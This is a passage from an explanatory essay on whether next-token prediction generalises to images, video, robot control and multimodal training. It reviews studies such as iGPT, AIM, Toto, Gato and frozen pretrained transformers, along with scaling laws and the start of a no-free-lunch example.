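It isn't obvious why predicting pixels should teach a network about objects. Text often contains the tasks people care about, such as a question followed by its answer, but pixels come without labels. OpenAI's explanation is that a network can continue many different pictures convincingly only if it has information about the objects in them. Consistent with this, OpenAI observed that models that predicted pixels better also had better features. It also found that the best features came from the middle of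 the network rather than the end, as one would expect if earlier layers extract information about the picture's contents and later layers use it to predict the next pixel.

This generality required much more compute. Training the 1.4-billion-weight model took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100, a graphics processor of the time, while a convolutional method of similar accuracy needed about 70. OpenAI concluded that compute can replace hand-coded knowledge of images, but that the model needed too much of it for practical use.

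El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues at Apple later scaled up this approach in *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024). They trained a family of models called AIM, with 0.6 to 7 billion weights, on 2 billion web images plus ImageNet. AIM predicts square patches instead of single pixels. With all but its output layers frozen, the largest model reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Larger models had lower prediction loss, and average accuracy on 15 image collections, from food to satellite photographs, rose with model size from 75.6% to 77.8%.

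AIM departs from the plain recipe in three ways. It predicts the brightness values of a patch and minimises the squared error, whereas a language model predicts probabilities for discrete tokens. During training, a randomly chosen stretch of patches at the start of each image can attend to each other in both directions. Extra layers, discarded after training, make the final prediction. In tests with the smallest model, replacing the brightness values with discrete codes lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, and restoring ordinary backward-looking attention lowered it by 0.8. Most of AIM's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on either change.

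Language also influenced AIM's training set. A separate network ranked 12.8 billion web images by how well each matched its caption, and the 2 billion used for training came from the top 15%. AIM itself was not trained on the captions.

Two methods that do not use next-token prediction, MAE and DINOv2, are useful comparisons for these results. MAE hides most of an image's patches and trains a network to reconstruct them. DINOv2 belongs to the same broad family as SimCLR and learns from altered copies of images.

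| Model | What it learns to do | Weights | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT (2020) | Predict the next pixel | 6.8 billion | 72.0% |
| SimCLR (2020) | Match altered copies | 375 million | 76.5% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 632 million | 80.9% |
| AIM (2024) | Predict the next patch | 6.5 billion | 84.0% |
| DINOv2 | Match altered copies | 1.0 billion | 86.4% |

The rise from 72.0% to 84.0% overstates the progress in next-element prediction. OpenAI used linear probes on images of only 64×64 pixels. El-Nouby and colleagues used an attentive probe, which learns how much weight to give each patch before it classifies the image. On their smallest model, this scored 78.2%, while a linear probe scored 70.0%. DINOv2 had an advantage over their models because it used higher-resolution images, which they say typically add 1 to 1.5 points on ImageNet. They still acknowledge that methods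 like DINOv2 give better features for a given model size.

### From still images to video

In *An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos*, Rajasegaran, Radosavovic and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Toto on about a trillion visual tokens. The data came from ImageNet and roughly 100,000 hours of mostly instructional video. Toto uses the architecture of LLaMA, Meta's language model. An existing tokenizer turned each 128×128 frame into 256 tokens, and sixteen frames made one sequence.

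The largest Toto model, with 1.1 billion weights, scored 75.3% on ImageNet, higher than an iGPT model with six times as many weights. It scored 74.4% on Kinetics-400, where the task is to name what people in short clips are doing. On the same test, VideoMAE, which learned by reconstructing hidden parts of videos, scored 79.8%, and DINOv2, which learned from still images, scored 84.4%. DINOv2's score suggests that a model can do well on Kinetics-400 with little knowledge of how things move.

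A test of object permanence depends more on motion. The model has to identify which cell of a 6×6 grid contains a ball that other objects may be hiding. After fine-tuning, a Toto model with 280 million weights was right 62.8% of the time when given 16 frames, compared with 55.2% for a network trained specifically for the task.

Rajasegaran and colleagues also used Toto's frozen features to control a robot arm. The arm picked up a cube in 63% of trials, compared with 75% when it used features from MVP, an earlier vision model trained for robotics. They describe the results as comparable. Each model had 16 trials, so the difference is two pickups, which is too small to show which model is better.

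Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, and the researchers suspect that this redundancy harms the features the model learns. A model can predict much of the next frame by copying the last one, so it learns little from the prediction. It may therefore learn far less from a trillion video tokens than from a trillion text tokens.

### One scaling law, different constants

Accuracy at a single size doesn't tell us whether the recipe behaves with images as it does with text. Henighan and colleagues approached that question in 2020 by measuring how the loss fell as their models grew. Their data included about 100 million web images and 100 hours of video cut into some 700,000 very short clips. They also generated mathematics problems by computer, and used OpenAI's results for GPT-3 to represent language. Outside language, the same scaling law (a fitted formula that relates a model's error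 to its size, data or compute) described the results in every domain:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is the number of weights, the amount of compute or the amount of data. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large x became. The other term is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds L∞. The exponent α sets how quickly this excess shrinks as x grows, and x₀ is the value of x at which it would equal 1. Henighan and colleagues interpret L∞ as an estimate of the entropy of the data, which assumes that a large enough transformer with unlimited data would model the data perfectly.

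For video, the fitted floor is 1.01, x₀ is 37,000 weights and α is 0.24. A model with 100 million weights should have a gap of (37,000 / 100,000,000)^0.24, or 0.15, and a total loss of 1.16 per token. With a billion weights, the gap should shrink to 0.086 and the loss to 1.10. That reduces the total loss by only 5.5%, but it reduces the gap, which is the part left to learn, by 42%.

The same calculation with their other fits gives:

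| Data | Floor | α | Gap at 100 million weights | Gap at 1 billion weights | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 images | 3.12 | 0.24 | 0.034 | 0.020 | 42% |
| 32×32 images | 2.20 | 0.13 | 0.156 | 0.116 | 26% |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.150 | 0.086 | 42% |
| Mathematics | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.233 | 0.161 | 31% |
| Language | Not estimated | 0.070 | 2.70 | 2.30 | 15% |

The sizes of the gaps aren't comparable between rows, because a token is a colour value in one domain and a piece of a word in another. Henighan and colleagues could not estimate a floor for language, so its "gap" is the whole loss, which makes progress in language look slower.

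A domain can follow the shared formula and still be out of reach. An 8×8 colour image has 192 tokens, so a gap of 0.020 per token adds up to about 4 for the image, and Henighan and colleagues call models of this size nearly perfect. At 32×32 the gap adds up to about 356. They estimate that reducing the gap to 1 per image would take about 1,900 petaflop-days (days of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second) at 8×8 and 2.7 × 10²⁶ at 32×32. The second figure is far more computing than anyone could supply, but recognising what is in a photograph doesn't require a perfect model of photographs.

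Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their 32×32-pixel image models to classify ImageNet pictures, and the classification error kept falling steadily as the models got larger, even where the prediction loss had almost stopped improving. Most of the loss on an image comes from unpredictable detail and only a little from information about which object it shows, so a model can get much better at recognition while its loss hardly changes.

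Toto's loss falls in proportion to compute^−0.0378, compared with compute^−0.048 for GPT-3. Ten times more compute therefore lowers the loss by 8.3% for Toto and 10.5% for GPT-3. Rajasegaran and colleagues, who developed Toto, draw the less favourable conclusion that visual prediction improves more slowly with scale than text prediction, though they warn that the two formulas are not directly comparable.

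Neither formula has a floor, which is an important reason for caution. If unpredictable detail, such as the texture of grass, makes up more of Toto's loss than of GPT-3's, Toto's total will fall more slowly even if the model learns everything else just as fast. Henighan and colleagues included a floor for video, and their exponent for compute was 0.14, about three times the figure for GPT-3. So the apparent ranking of video and language depends on whether one subtracts the floor, and only video has an estimate of it.

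The evidence for another similarity between domains has weakened since 2020. Henighan and colleagues reported that the best model size grows roughly as compute^0.7 in every domain. Yan and colleagues object that the earlier study used losses from partway through long training runs to estimate what shorter runs would have achieved, which exaggerates the benefit of larger models. They found an exponent of 0.55 for 32×32 images, compared with 0.65 in the earlier study. Some of the agreement across domains may therefore have come from applying the same flawed method to all of them.

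### The cost of raw pixels

Yan and colleagues tested how far the simplest version of the recipe, with no image tokenizer, could go. They trained networks on JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million images, at 16×16, 32×32 and 64×64 pixels. At each resolution they fixed five compute budgets and trained seven networks on each, for 105 runs in total. Within a budget, a smaller network trains on more pixels and a larger one on fewer, so the best result shows how to balance size and data. Comparing budgets shows how that balance changes as compute grows.

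The resulting trends predicted new results well. For a run with five times the largest earlier budget, the researchers forecast an ImageNet accuracy of 46.39% and measured 46.41%. They also had models complete the bottom half of images and measured the distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. They forecast a distance of 244 and measured 240.

But the best balance between network size and data depends on what the model is for. By extrapolation, with a budget of 10²⁴ operations at 32×32 resolution, the best features for classification would come from a network of about 40 billion weights trained on 4.1 billion images. For completing pictures, a network of about 10 billion weights trained on 16.4 billion images would be better. Yan and colleagues suggest that recognition needs mainly abstract information, which a moderate amount of data supplies, while generation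 also needs rare objects and fine textures. Similarly, raising the resolution from 32×32 to 64×64 improved classification only slightly but clearly improved the completed pictures.

Using one pixel model for both purposes requires a compromise, because no single allocation of the budget is best for both. This doesn't mean that the recipe fails at either.

The main obstacle is compute. Yan and colleagues project that a 64×64 model could reach 84.9% on ImageNet with 10²⁴ operations, 81 billion weights and about half a billion images, which is not many more images than they already had. MAE and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, reach about 80% with 4.6 × 10²⁰ and 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations. Predicting raw pixels would thus take thousands of times more compute for similar recognition accuracy.

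The researchers expect this to become feasible within five years if the compute used for leading AI models continues to grow four- to fivefold annually. Their projected run needs about 3,000 times as much compute as the largest one they tested, which would take five to six years of such growth. The projection also assumes that the trends hold over that whole range, and the researchers warn that they may not. Even if the forecast is right and developers have enough compute to use the method, they may prefer methods that need less.

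### Performing visual tasks from examples

In *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models*, Bai, Geng and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the in-context learning of language models in a model trained without any text. They trained the Large Vision Model, a transformer with 3 billion weights, on 420 billion tokens from 1.64 billion images and video frames.

The training data consisted of "visual sentences", sequences of up to 16 images. Some contained a single photograph, some contained consecutive video frames, and others alternated photographs with annotations drawn as pictures, such as a map of distances from the camera or a stick figure of someone's pose. To get a distance map for a new photograph, the user gives the model seven photographs, each followed by its map, and then the new one. The model then generates an image, which should be the missing map.

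On a test of separating an object from its background, the Large Vision Model scored between 48 and 51 out of 100 on four groups of categories. The score measures how far the predicted and true regions overlap. The best earlier method that worked from visual examples scored between 24 and 30. The new model was also better at locating objects, but worse than some older methods at colouring black-and-white pictures. When Bai and colleagues tested it on marking key points on objects in a collection it had not trained on, 81.2% of its points were correct, compared with 78.6% for the best of three specialised systems. They nevertheless say that specialised models generally do better.

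Most of these tasks had appeared in the training data in the same format, so the examples in the prompt may only indicate which familiar task to perform. There is less evidence for new tasks, and it consists mainly of selected pictures. The model sometimes completed the abstract patterns found in non-verbal intelligence tests, though the researchers say that finding a general ability there takes "considerable squinting". When given examples of counting, the model treated the task as a change of style and drew a pear-shaped apple. It also could not continue sequences of digits.

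*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that the video generator Veo 3 could outline objects, detect edges and solve simple mazes, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. "Zero-shot" means without examples of the task. The result suggests that training on video can produce broad visual skills. However, Veo 3 follows written instructions, so its success does not come from visual data alone. It also generates video by diffusion, which does not predict tokens in order, so the result is not evidence for the autoregressive recipe.

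### Learning from a child's point of view

Web photographs differ from what a child sees because people have chosen and framed them, usually with the main object near the centre. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used SAYCam, a set of video recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children. The researchers trained networks on the video without labels, then fitted linear probes to the frozen features. The probes distinguished between everyday categories in a child's surroundings with high accuracy, and often needed only a handful of training examples to recognise new members of a category.

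Orhan and Lake extended this work in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023). The recordings from all three children amount to about 40 days of waking experience, yet the networks learned to categorise objects and, less reliably, to separate them from their backgrounds. Orhan and Lake conclude that strong biases, such as innate knowledge of objects and categories, "may be unnecessary". Some developmental psychologists hold that infants need such knowledge to learn about objects and categories.

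The word "may" matters because the comparison with children is unfair in both directions. A child a few years old has had far more than 40 days of visual experience, along with sound and touch, and can pick up an object to see its other side. The networks only received recordings, but they learned by stochastic gradient descent, which brains probably can't carry out in the same form. If biological learning is less efficient, a child might need innate knowledge that the networks could do without.

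The study also offers less support for next-token prediction than for general learning methods. Most of its networks learned by matching altered copies of an image or by filling in hidden patches. The networks included both convolutional networks and transformers. The researchers also trained some GPT-style models with 730 million weights to predict the tokens of video frames. When these models were used to complete the lower half of pictures, the objects in the completions were imperfect.

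The networks also relied on assumptions about images. The methods that match altered copies of a picture make those copies by cropping, mirroring and recolouring it, then train the network to give them similar vectors. This in effect teaches the network that an object remains the same when it moves or the light changes. A person supplied that knowledge about vision, though it is much weaker than an innate concept of an object.

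### Which part of the recipe deserves the credit?

A good result does not reveal which part of the recipe produced it. A fair comparison changes one part and keeps the others fixed. El-Nouby and colleagues did this with AIM's smallest model, and Rajasegaran and colleagues with a 280-million-weight Toto, in both cases after training on ImageNet alone:

| Model | Change | ImageNet accuracy before | After |
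|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Fill in hidden patches (75% hidden) instead of predicting the next | 78.2% | 77.8% |
| AIM | Fill in hidden patches (50% hidden) instead of predicting the next | 78.2% | 70.3% |
| AIM | Predict patches in a fixed random order instead of row by row | 77.4% | 75.7% |
| AIM | Train on whole images instead of random crops | 78.2% | 63.5% |
| Toto | Use GPT-2's architecture instead of LLaMA's | 53.2% | 48.5% |
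| Toto | Use Mamba, a sequence model without attention | 53.2% | 40.7% |

Next-patch prediction did well, but filling in hidden patches was almost as good once the researchers hid enough of the image. In OpenAI's iGPT experiments, a version that filled in hidden pixels had worse frozen features but did better when OpenAI fine-tuned the whole network. The objective therefore matters less than the success of language models might suggest, provided that it forces the network to work out missing parts of the data.

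Architecture made a larger difference in the Toto experiment. Attention appears to help, since Mamba scored 12.5 points below LLaMA. But GPT-2 and LLaMA, both transformers, differed by 4.7 points, so smaller design choices matter too. A single comparison at one size also can't rule out that Mamba would catch up with better settings.

In the table, AIM's accuracy fell by almost 15 points without random crops, more than for any change to the objective or the order of patches. El-Nouby and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training images that don't carry over to new ones. Cropping adds variety to a small collection of images, so it would probably matter less with 2 billion images, which are already varied.

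Convolutional networks show that vision does not require a transformer. Their built-in assumptions suit images so well that the transformer iGPT needed about 36 times as much computing to match a convolutional method. But iGPT matched it without those assumptions, so they reduce the computing needed to learn vision and are not required for it.

Image and video generation is a harder case for the recipe, because many leading generators, including Stable Diffusion and Veo 3, use diffusion. To train a diffusion model, a developer adds random noise to images and trains a network to estimate the noise. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little from the whole picture at each step, so it doesn't have to produce the parts of the picture in any order. A next-pixel model has to make 16,384 predictions one after another for a 128×128 image, and it can't go back to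 correct an early mistake.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that next-pixel prediction has fallen far behind mainstream methods since iGPT. Autoregressive models that work on compressed tokens are more competitive, as LlamaGen and Emu3 show. Which objective is better remains hard to say, because the best-known generators also differ in data, size and tokenizer. A fair test would train the same transformer once with each objective, using the same images and the same amount of compute.

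Diffusion weakens the case for next-token prediction more than the case for transformers. Many diffusion models use a transformer to estimate the noise, and all of them learn by gradient descent. For vision, the evidence therefore suggests that success comes mostly from training a large, flexible network by gradient descent on a great deal of unlabelled data, which the successful methods have in common. Next-token prediction is one objective that works, and its particular advantage is that it applies to pictures and sentences in exactly the same way, so a developer can put both into the same sequence and train a single network on them.

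## Can one network learn several domains at once, and does one help another?

Most of the image and video models above were separate from any language model. A stronger test of generality is to train a single network on several domains. This could succeed in two ways. Coexistence means one set of weights handles many domains. Transfer means learning one domain makes the network better at another, or quicker to learn it. Coexistence doesn't require transfer, because a network could store what it learns about each domain separately.

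### Text, images and robot arms in one sequence

In an early and unusually broad test at DeepMind, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022, *A Generalist Agent*) trained Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion weights, to play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

The researchers first turned all of this into one kind of sequence. Pieces of text became the numbers 0 to 31,999. Button presses became numbers from 0 to 1,023, so the same number can stand for a piece of a word or for a button. Joint positions and torques are continuous, so the researchers squeezed each value into the range from −1 to 1, divided that range into 1,024 bins, and numbered the bins from 32,000 upwards. They cut images into patches of 16×16 pixels, and a small convolutional network turned each patch into a vector.

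A recorded game then becomes a long series of observations and actions, with a separator between each observation and the action that followed it. To act, Gato receives an observation and generates an action one token at a time. A program converts those tokens back into a button press or a movement, and the game or robot supplies the next observation.

Gato's training loss counted only text and action tokens, so the model took images as input but never learned to predict them. The recorded actions came mostly from specialist reinforcement-learning agents, so Gato learned to imitate experts rather than having to discover how to play.

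Reed and colleagues scored each simulated task on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the specialist's performance. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size that they trained only on Atari did so on 44. The researchers suggest that a larger Gato might do as well, and say they kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time. But the Atari games supplied less than a tenth of Gato's training sequences, so the comparison doesn't show whether Gato did worse because it was too small or because it trained too little on Atari.

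For transfer, the researchers held out four tasks and pretrained smaller versions of Gato on different selections of data. They then fine-tuned each version on a limited number of demonstrations:

- On balancing a pole and on a simulated assembly task, pretraining on everything worked best. Pretraining on text and images alone made no difference to the first and hurt the second.
- On collecting apples in a simulated 3D world, text and images did help, perhaps because the scenes look fairly natural.
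- On the Atari game Boxing, a network with no pretraining seemed to do better than all the pretrained ones.

Gato's most striking success was in stacking blocks with a robot arm. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, it succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. However, its earlier training had included thousands of recordings of the same arm stacking red on blue. Gato is good evidence that one network can learn several domains at once and that learning one task can help with similar ones, but only weak evidence that learning one domain helps with a distant one.

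### Training from scratch on text, images and sound

Many later systems added images to a finished language model, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from the combined training. Researchers have therefore begun to train models on several modalities from the start. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that such models follow scaling laws much like those of language models. It also compares a design that feeds images into the shared transformer early with one that first processes them separately. The comparison covered 457 models, according to *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026). Both designs reached about the same loss for the same compute, so a separate vision module offers no inherent advantage by that measure. The early design also needed fewer weights.

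The most detailed measurements of competition come from Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*. They ran 268 experiments with text, images and sound, using next-token prediction throughout. Their models were mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each layer contains several small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a learned router sends each token to a few of them. Leaving out a term for repeated data, their formula for the loss on one modality is:

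L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × exp(c(1 − h))

D_eff = D × exp(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂)

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens from the modality in question. That modality makes up a share h of all the training tokens, and the other two make up h₁ and h₂. The coefficient c describes how much effective size the modality loses by sharing the network. The coefficients v describe whether each of the other modalities adds to its effective data or takes away from it:

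| Added data | Effect on text (v) | Effect on images (v) | Effect on sound (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| Images | −0.56 | – | −0.80 |
| Sound | 0.15 | 0.13 | – |

The two positive values are too unstable to distinguish from zero. Otherwise every modality interferes with the others, and images interfere most.

These coefficients affect the loss less than their size suggests. If a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens, the formula predicts the same effect on text as removing about 50 billion text tokens and shrinking the network by 4%. With the fitted exponents, that raises the two reducible parts of the text loss by less than 2% each and leaves the floor E unchanged. With equal amounts of text and images, those parts rise by 8 to 10%. The effect on sound is much larger. When sound makes up a tenth of the mix, the network's effective size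 for sound is only 19% of its real size, compared with 66% for text when text makes up a tenth.

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much more compute a model trained on both text and image data needs to reach the same text loss as a model trained on text alone. With 10, 20 and 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens, the mixed model needed 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9% more compute. If the compute used on text had stayed the same, the added tokens would have raised the total by 10%, 20% and 30%, so the mixed model must have used slightly less compute on text. The image data therefore helped with text, but less than using the same compute on more text would have. Some of that help may have come from writing rather than pictures, since the image data consisted of captioned images and illustrated web documents.

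A third study, *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), found almost no conflict between learning text and learning visual data. It compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with one trained on the same text plus roughly as much video. The second model predicted ordinary web text at least as well as the first. Training on captioned images made text prediction slightly worse, but the researchers suspect that the captions, which differ from ordinary prose, caused this rather than the images.

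The studies disagree more sharply about whether text helps a network to produce images. Tong and colleagues found that adding text improved image generation. Khandelwal and colleagues found that text helped their models predict captions from images (v = 0.40) but hurt their prediction of image tokens (v = −0.72). Several differences in set-up could explain this. Tong and colleagues trained the image side by diffusion and gave text and images separate feed-forward layers, so the two competed for fewer shared parameters. They also usually encoded input images with SigLIP 2, a frozen encoder already trained on captioned pictures. Khandelwal and colleagues' result is more relevant to autoregressive training.

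It is also unclear whether competition fades as models grow. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* describes a 2023 formula by Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues in which the help two modalities give each other is constant, while the competition terms shrink as model size and data grow. Under this formula, help must eventually outweigh competition. In Khandelwal and colleagues' formula, a negative v stays negative at every size, though its effect on the loss shrinks. Part of the answer is thus built into each formula, and only experiments at sizes where their predictions differ could decide between them.

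### Where one modality helps another

Wu and colleagues offer the clearest case of images helping with text. They tested models on spatial puzzles posed entirely in words, such as finding the way through a maze. Models trained on text and images beat models trained on the same text alone, and the gap widened as the models grew to 3 billion weights. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed, so the gain seems specific to spatial problems. But the mixed models trained on 75 billion extra tokens. A stricter control would have given the text-only models extra captions and documents without the pictures.

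Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures, and others on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of plain text, video or captioned images. All the mixed models gave more accurate answers than the model trained only on questions, despite seeing a fifth as much question data.

They found the same for robot navigation. The model sees four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and predicts the next view. Replacing half of 100 billion navigation tokens with general video improved route planning. In another test with a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, performance levelled off once navigation made up 1% of the data. Some of these gains may come from variety alone, because a hundred billion tokens of one narrow kind of data may contain little new information. Even so, the results go well beyond Gato's, where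 text and images rarely helped with control.

Training in one domain can help another without the reverse being true. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta and Oxford, adding text improved both image understanding and image generation. Training on image understanding improved generation but slightly worsened text prediction. Training on image generation did little to improve either of the other two skills. The researchers kept the image data fixed and added up to 200 billion text tokens, so the models with the most text also had far more training in total.

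### Reusing a text model's weights on other data

Joint training mixes the domains from the start, but one can also train a network on text first, freeze most of it, and test how useful the frozen part is in another domain. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) did this with GPT-2 in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* and called the result a Frozen Pretrained Transformer.

They froze all the attention and feed-forward layers, which do nearly all the computing. For each new task they trained only four small parts: an input layer that converts the new data into vectors, an output layer that reads off the answer, the position encodings, and the scale and shift settings used to normalise the numbers passing between layers. For small photographs, these parts held about 107,000 of the network's 124 million weights, or 0.086%. The network could still combine information from different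 positions only through attention weights learned from text.

The seven tasks ranged from logic to biology. The random network in the table below has the same design and is also frozen, but it was never trained on text.

| Task | Frozen, trained on text | Frozen, random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a half-hidden string of bits | 100% | 75.8% | 100% |
| Compare two strings bit by bit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
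| Work out nested list operations | 38.4% | 34.3% | 38% |
| Recognise handwritten digits | 98.0% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| Classify CIFAR-10 photographs, in patches | 68.2% | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| Classify CIFAR-10 photographs, by grey pixel | 38.6% | 36.1% | 42% |
| Identify a protein's fold from its sequence | 12.7% | 9.3% | 9% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that the frozen network performed about as well as a fully trained one, and that language models learn computations that don't depend on the modality. If so, training on text alone would produce something close to a general-purpose processor.

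Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* that the comparison was unfair. Lu and colleagues had used a learning rate (the step size in gradient descent) of 0.001 for nearly all tasks, which is just below the point where full training of GPT-2 breaks down. Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and kept the best rate for each set-up. They also fixed the list task, in which the software had cut long problems short and dropped the closing brackets, making many of them impossible to solve.

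| Set-up | List operations | Digits | CIFAR-10, patches | CIFAR-10, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, trained on text | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully trained from text weights | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

The frozen network now performs worse than full training on every task, by more than 10 points on three of them, which contradicts the idea that it is a ready-made universal processor.

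There is evidence for a more modest form of transfer. Training on text helped the frozen networks on all four tasks. When the whole network was then trained on the new task, starting from text weights added 5.8 points on pixel-by-pixel photographs and a little on digits, with no clear difference on the other two. On every task except list operations, the text-trained network also needed the fewest steps to match the frozen network's accuracy. The largest gain came on the photographs, where the network had the least information to work with, since it received 1,024 grey values in sequence and no indication of which pixels were neighbours. Text seems to give a network a useful starting point for such data, though plenty of training on the new data can often make up for not having it.

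### Learning from data with no content

One way to find out what text can teach a network about pixels is to replace the text with artificial data that contains no facts. Lu and colleagues pretrained a network only on restoring strings of random bits, froze it, and tested it on the other tasks. It reached 97.8% on digits, almost as good as the text-trained network. But it barely beat a network with random weights on CIFAR-10 photographs, and did worse than one on proteins.

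They also filled a new network with random weights that had the same average and spread in each layer as GPT-2's. This kept the overall scale of GPT-2's weights but nothing else it had learned. On digits, it gave most of the benefit of pretraining on text (97.2%, compared with 91.7% for ordinary random weights and 98.0% for the real ones), and on proteins about half. On both versions of CIFAR-10, it did worse than ordinary random weights. Some of the apparent transfer therefore comes only from better-scaled starting weights, while some depends on how the learned weights are arranged.

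Artificial data can help during joint training too. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes models that trained on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion tokens of images, which ranged from plain coloured rectangles to real photographs. The researchers compared each one's perplexity on text with that of a model trained on the text alone:

| Images added | Change in text perplexity |
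|---|---|
| Single solid colours | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

Lower is better, so solid colours helped with English, while photographs made it worse. Similarly, in the reverse experiment, image prediction improved most when the accompanying "text" consisted of words like "aaaa", each a single letter repeated a few times. Real web text helped less.

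A solid blue rectangle contains no information about English, so this benefit cannot be a transfer of knowledge. Presumably the easy task improves the course of training while using very little of the network's capacity. The researchers interpret the results as a combination of two effects, a general benefit from training together and a competition for capacity that grows with the difficulty of the data. The results fit that explanation, but the differences are small and every run used the same random seed, so it isn't clear how much they would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

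### Could it be two networks in one?

A network that does well in two domains could still be what Chemla and Nefdt describe, two specialised networks joined by a switch. Competition between modalities doesn't rule this out either, since two separate parts would still compete for the network's capacity. Transfer is harder to explain this way. If the part that handles spatial puzzles in words were cut off from the part that handles pictures, training on pictures should not improve performance on those puzzles in particular.

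The frozen networks provide more direct evidence. Their attention and feed-forward weights were fixed before they received any photographs, so those weights could not have developed a separate part for processing images. On CIFAR-10 the networks still beat ones with random weights, and giving the random weights the same scale did not reproduce the benefit. Some of the same learned machinery must therefore have served both text and images. Lu and colleagues partly observed this machinery in the task with hidden bits, where the frozen attention layers picked out the stored string most similar to the damaged one.

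Mixture-of-experts models come close to containing the switch that Chemla and Nefdt imagine, because the router can reserve experts for each modality. Tong and colleagues examined a model with 256 experts per layer and found partial separation. Most experts mainly processed text, but later layers had more experts for images and more that handled both. Khandelwal and colleagues found no separation by modality in their models, which had only 16 experts. All these models use the same attention layers for every modality, so part of the network would be shared even if the experts were completely separate.

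Some separation between modalities seems useful, and the best design found so far shares some parts of the network and separates others. When Tong and colleagues gave text and images their own feed-forward layers, text perplexity fell from 15.93 to 15.13 and generated images followed their prompts slightly better. The change also added weights, though not computation per token. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* likewise recommends separate feed-forward layers to reduce competition between modalities and shared attention to let them help each other.

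However, tasks that use the same components don't necessarily share what they learn. In Tong and colleagues' model, describing an image and generating one activated nearly the same experts. But in a more controlled experiment, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that some knowledge didn't transfer between the two skills. The researchers trained models on computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes and removed one concept, such as yellow, from either the question-answering or the drawing data. A model that had learned to answer questions about yellow objects could not draw them, and one that had learned to draw them could not answer questions about them. The same was true of shapes. Knowledge of size, number and spatial relations did carry over from answering to drawing, but mostly not from drawing to answering.

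But the separation was incomplete. When the researchers later added the missing examples, models that had already drawn yellow objects learned to answer questions about them much faster than models that had never encountered yellow. Learning to draw had changed the network in a way that helped with question answering, but only after further training had connected the two.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks trained on different modalities come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, because the same reality lies behind all the data. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* cites its own results as support for the hypothesis. Adding text to the training data improved image prediction even when the images had no captions, as if the text had taught the network about the world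 the images show.

Its later experiment weakens that interpretation. Strings of repeated letters improved image prediction more than real text did, even though they describe nothing. The fact that "yellow" did not transfer between drawing and answering also counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, since both tasks concerned the same simple scenes. Neither result refutes it, because two networks could represent many things similarly without being able to use each other's knowledge. But better prediction after joint training does not by itself show that a network has learned the same representation from text and images.

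## Why would one learner suit such different kinds of data?

Sentences, photographs and robot movements seem to have little in common, yet the same kind of model learns something from each. This seems to conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, a 1990s result that people often cite to argue that every kind of problem needs its own kind of learner.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A small example shows the main idea. Suppose a learner is trying to work out a function that takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. There are eight possible combinations of inputs, from 000 to 111, and a function can return either value for each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible functions. The learner has seen five answers: 011 gives 1, while 000, 001, 010 and 100 give 0. It has to predict the other three.

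One rule that fits is "return 1 if at least two inputs are 1". Another is "return 1 if the second and third inputs are both 1". Eight functions fit in total, one for each way of filling in the missing answers. The last column below shows how many of the missing answers a learner would get right if it followed the first rule, which predicts 1 for all of them.

| Answer for 101 | Answer for 110 | Answer for 111 | Correct predictions |
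|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 (second rule) | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
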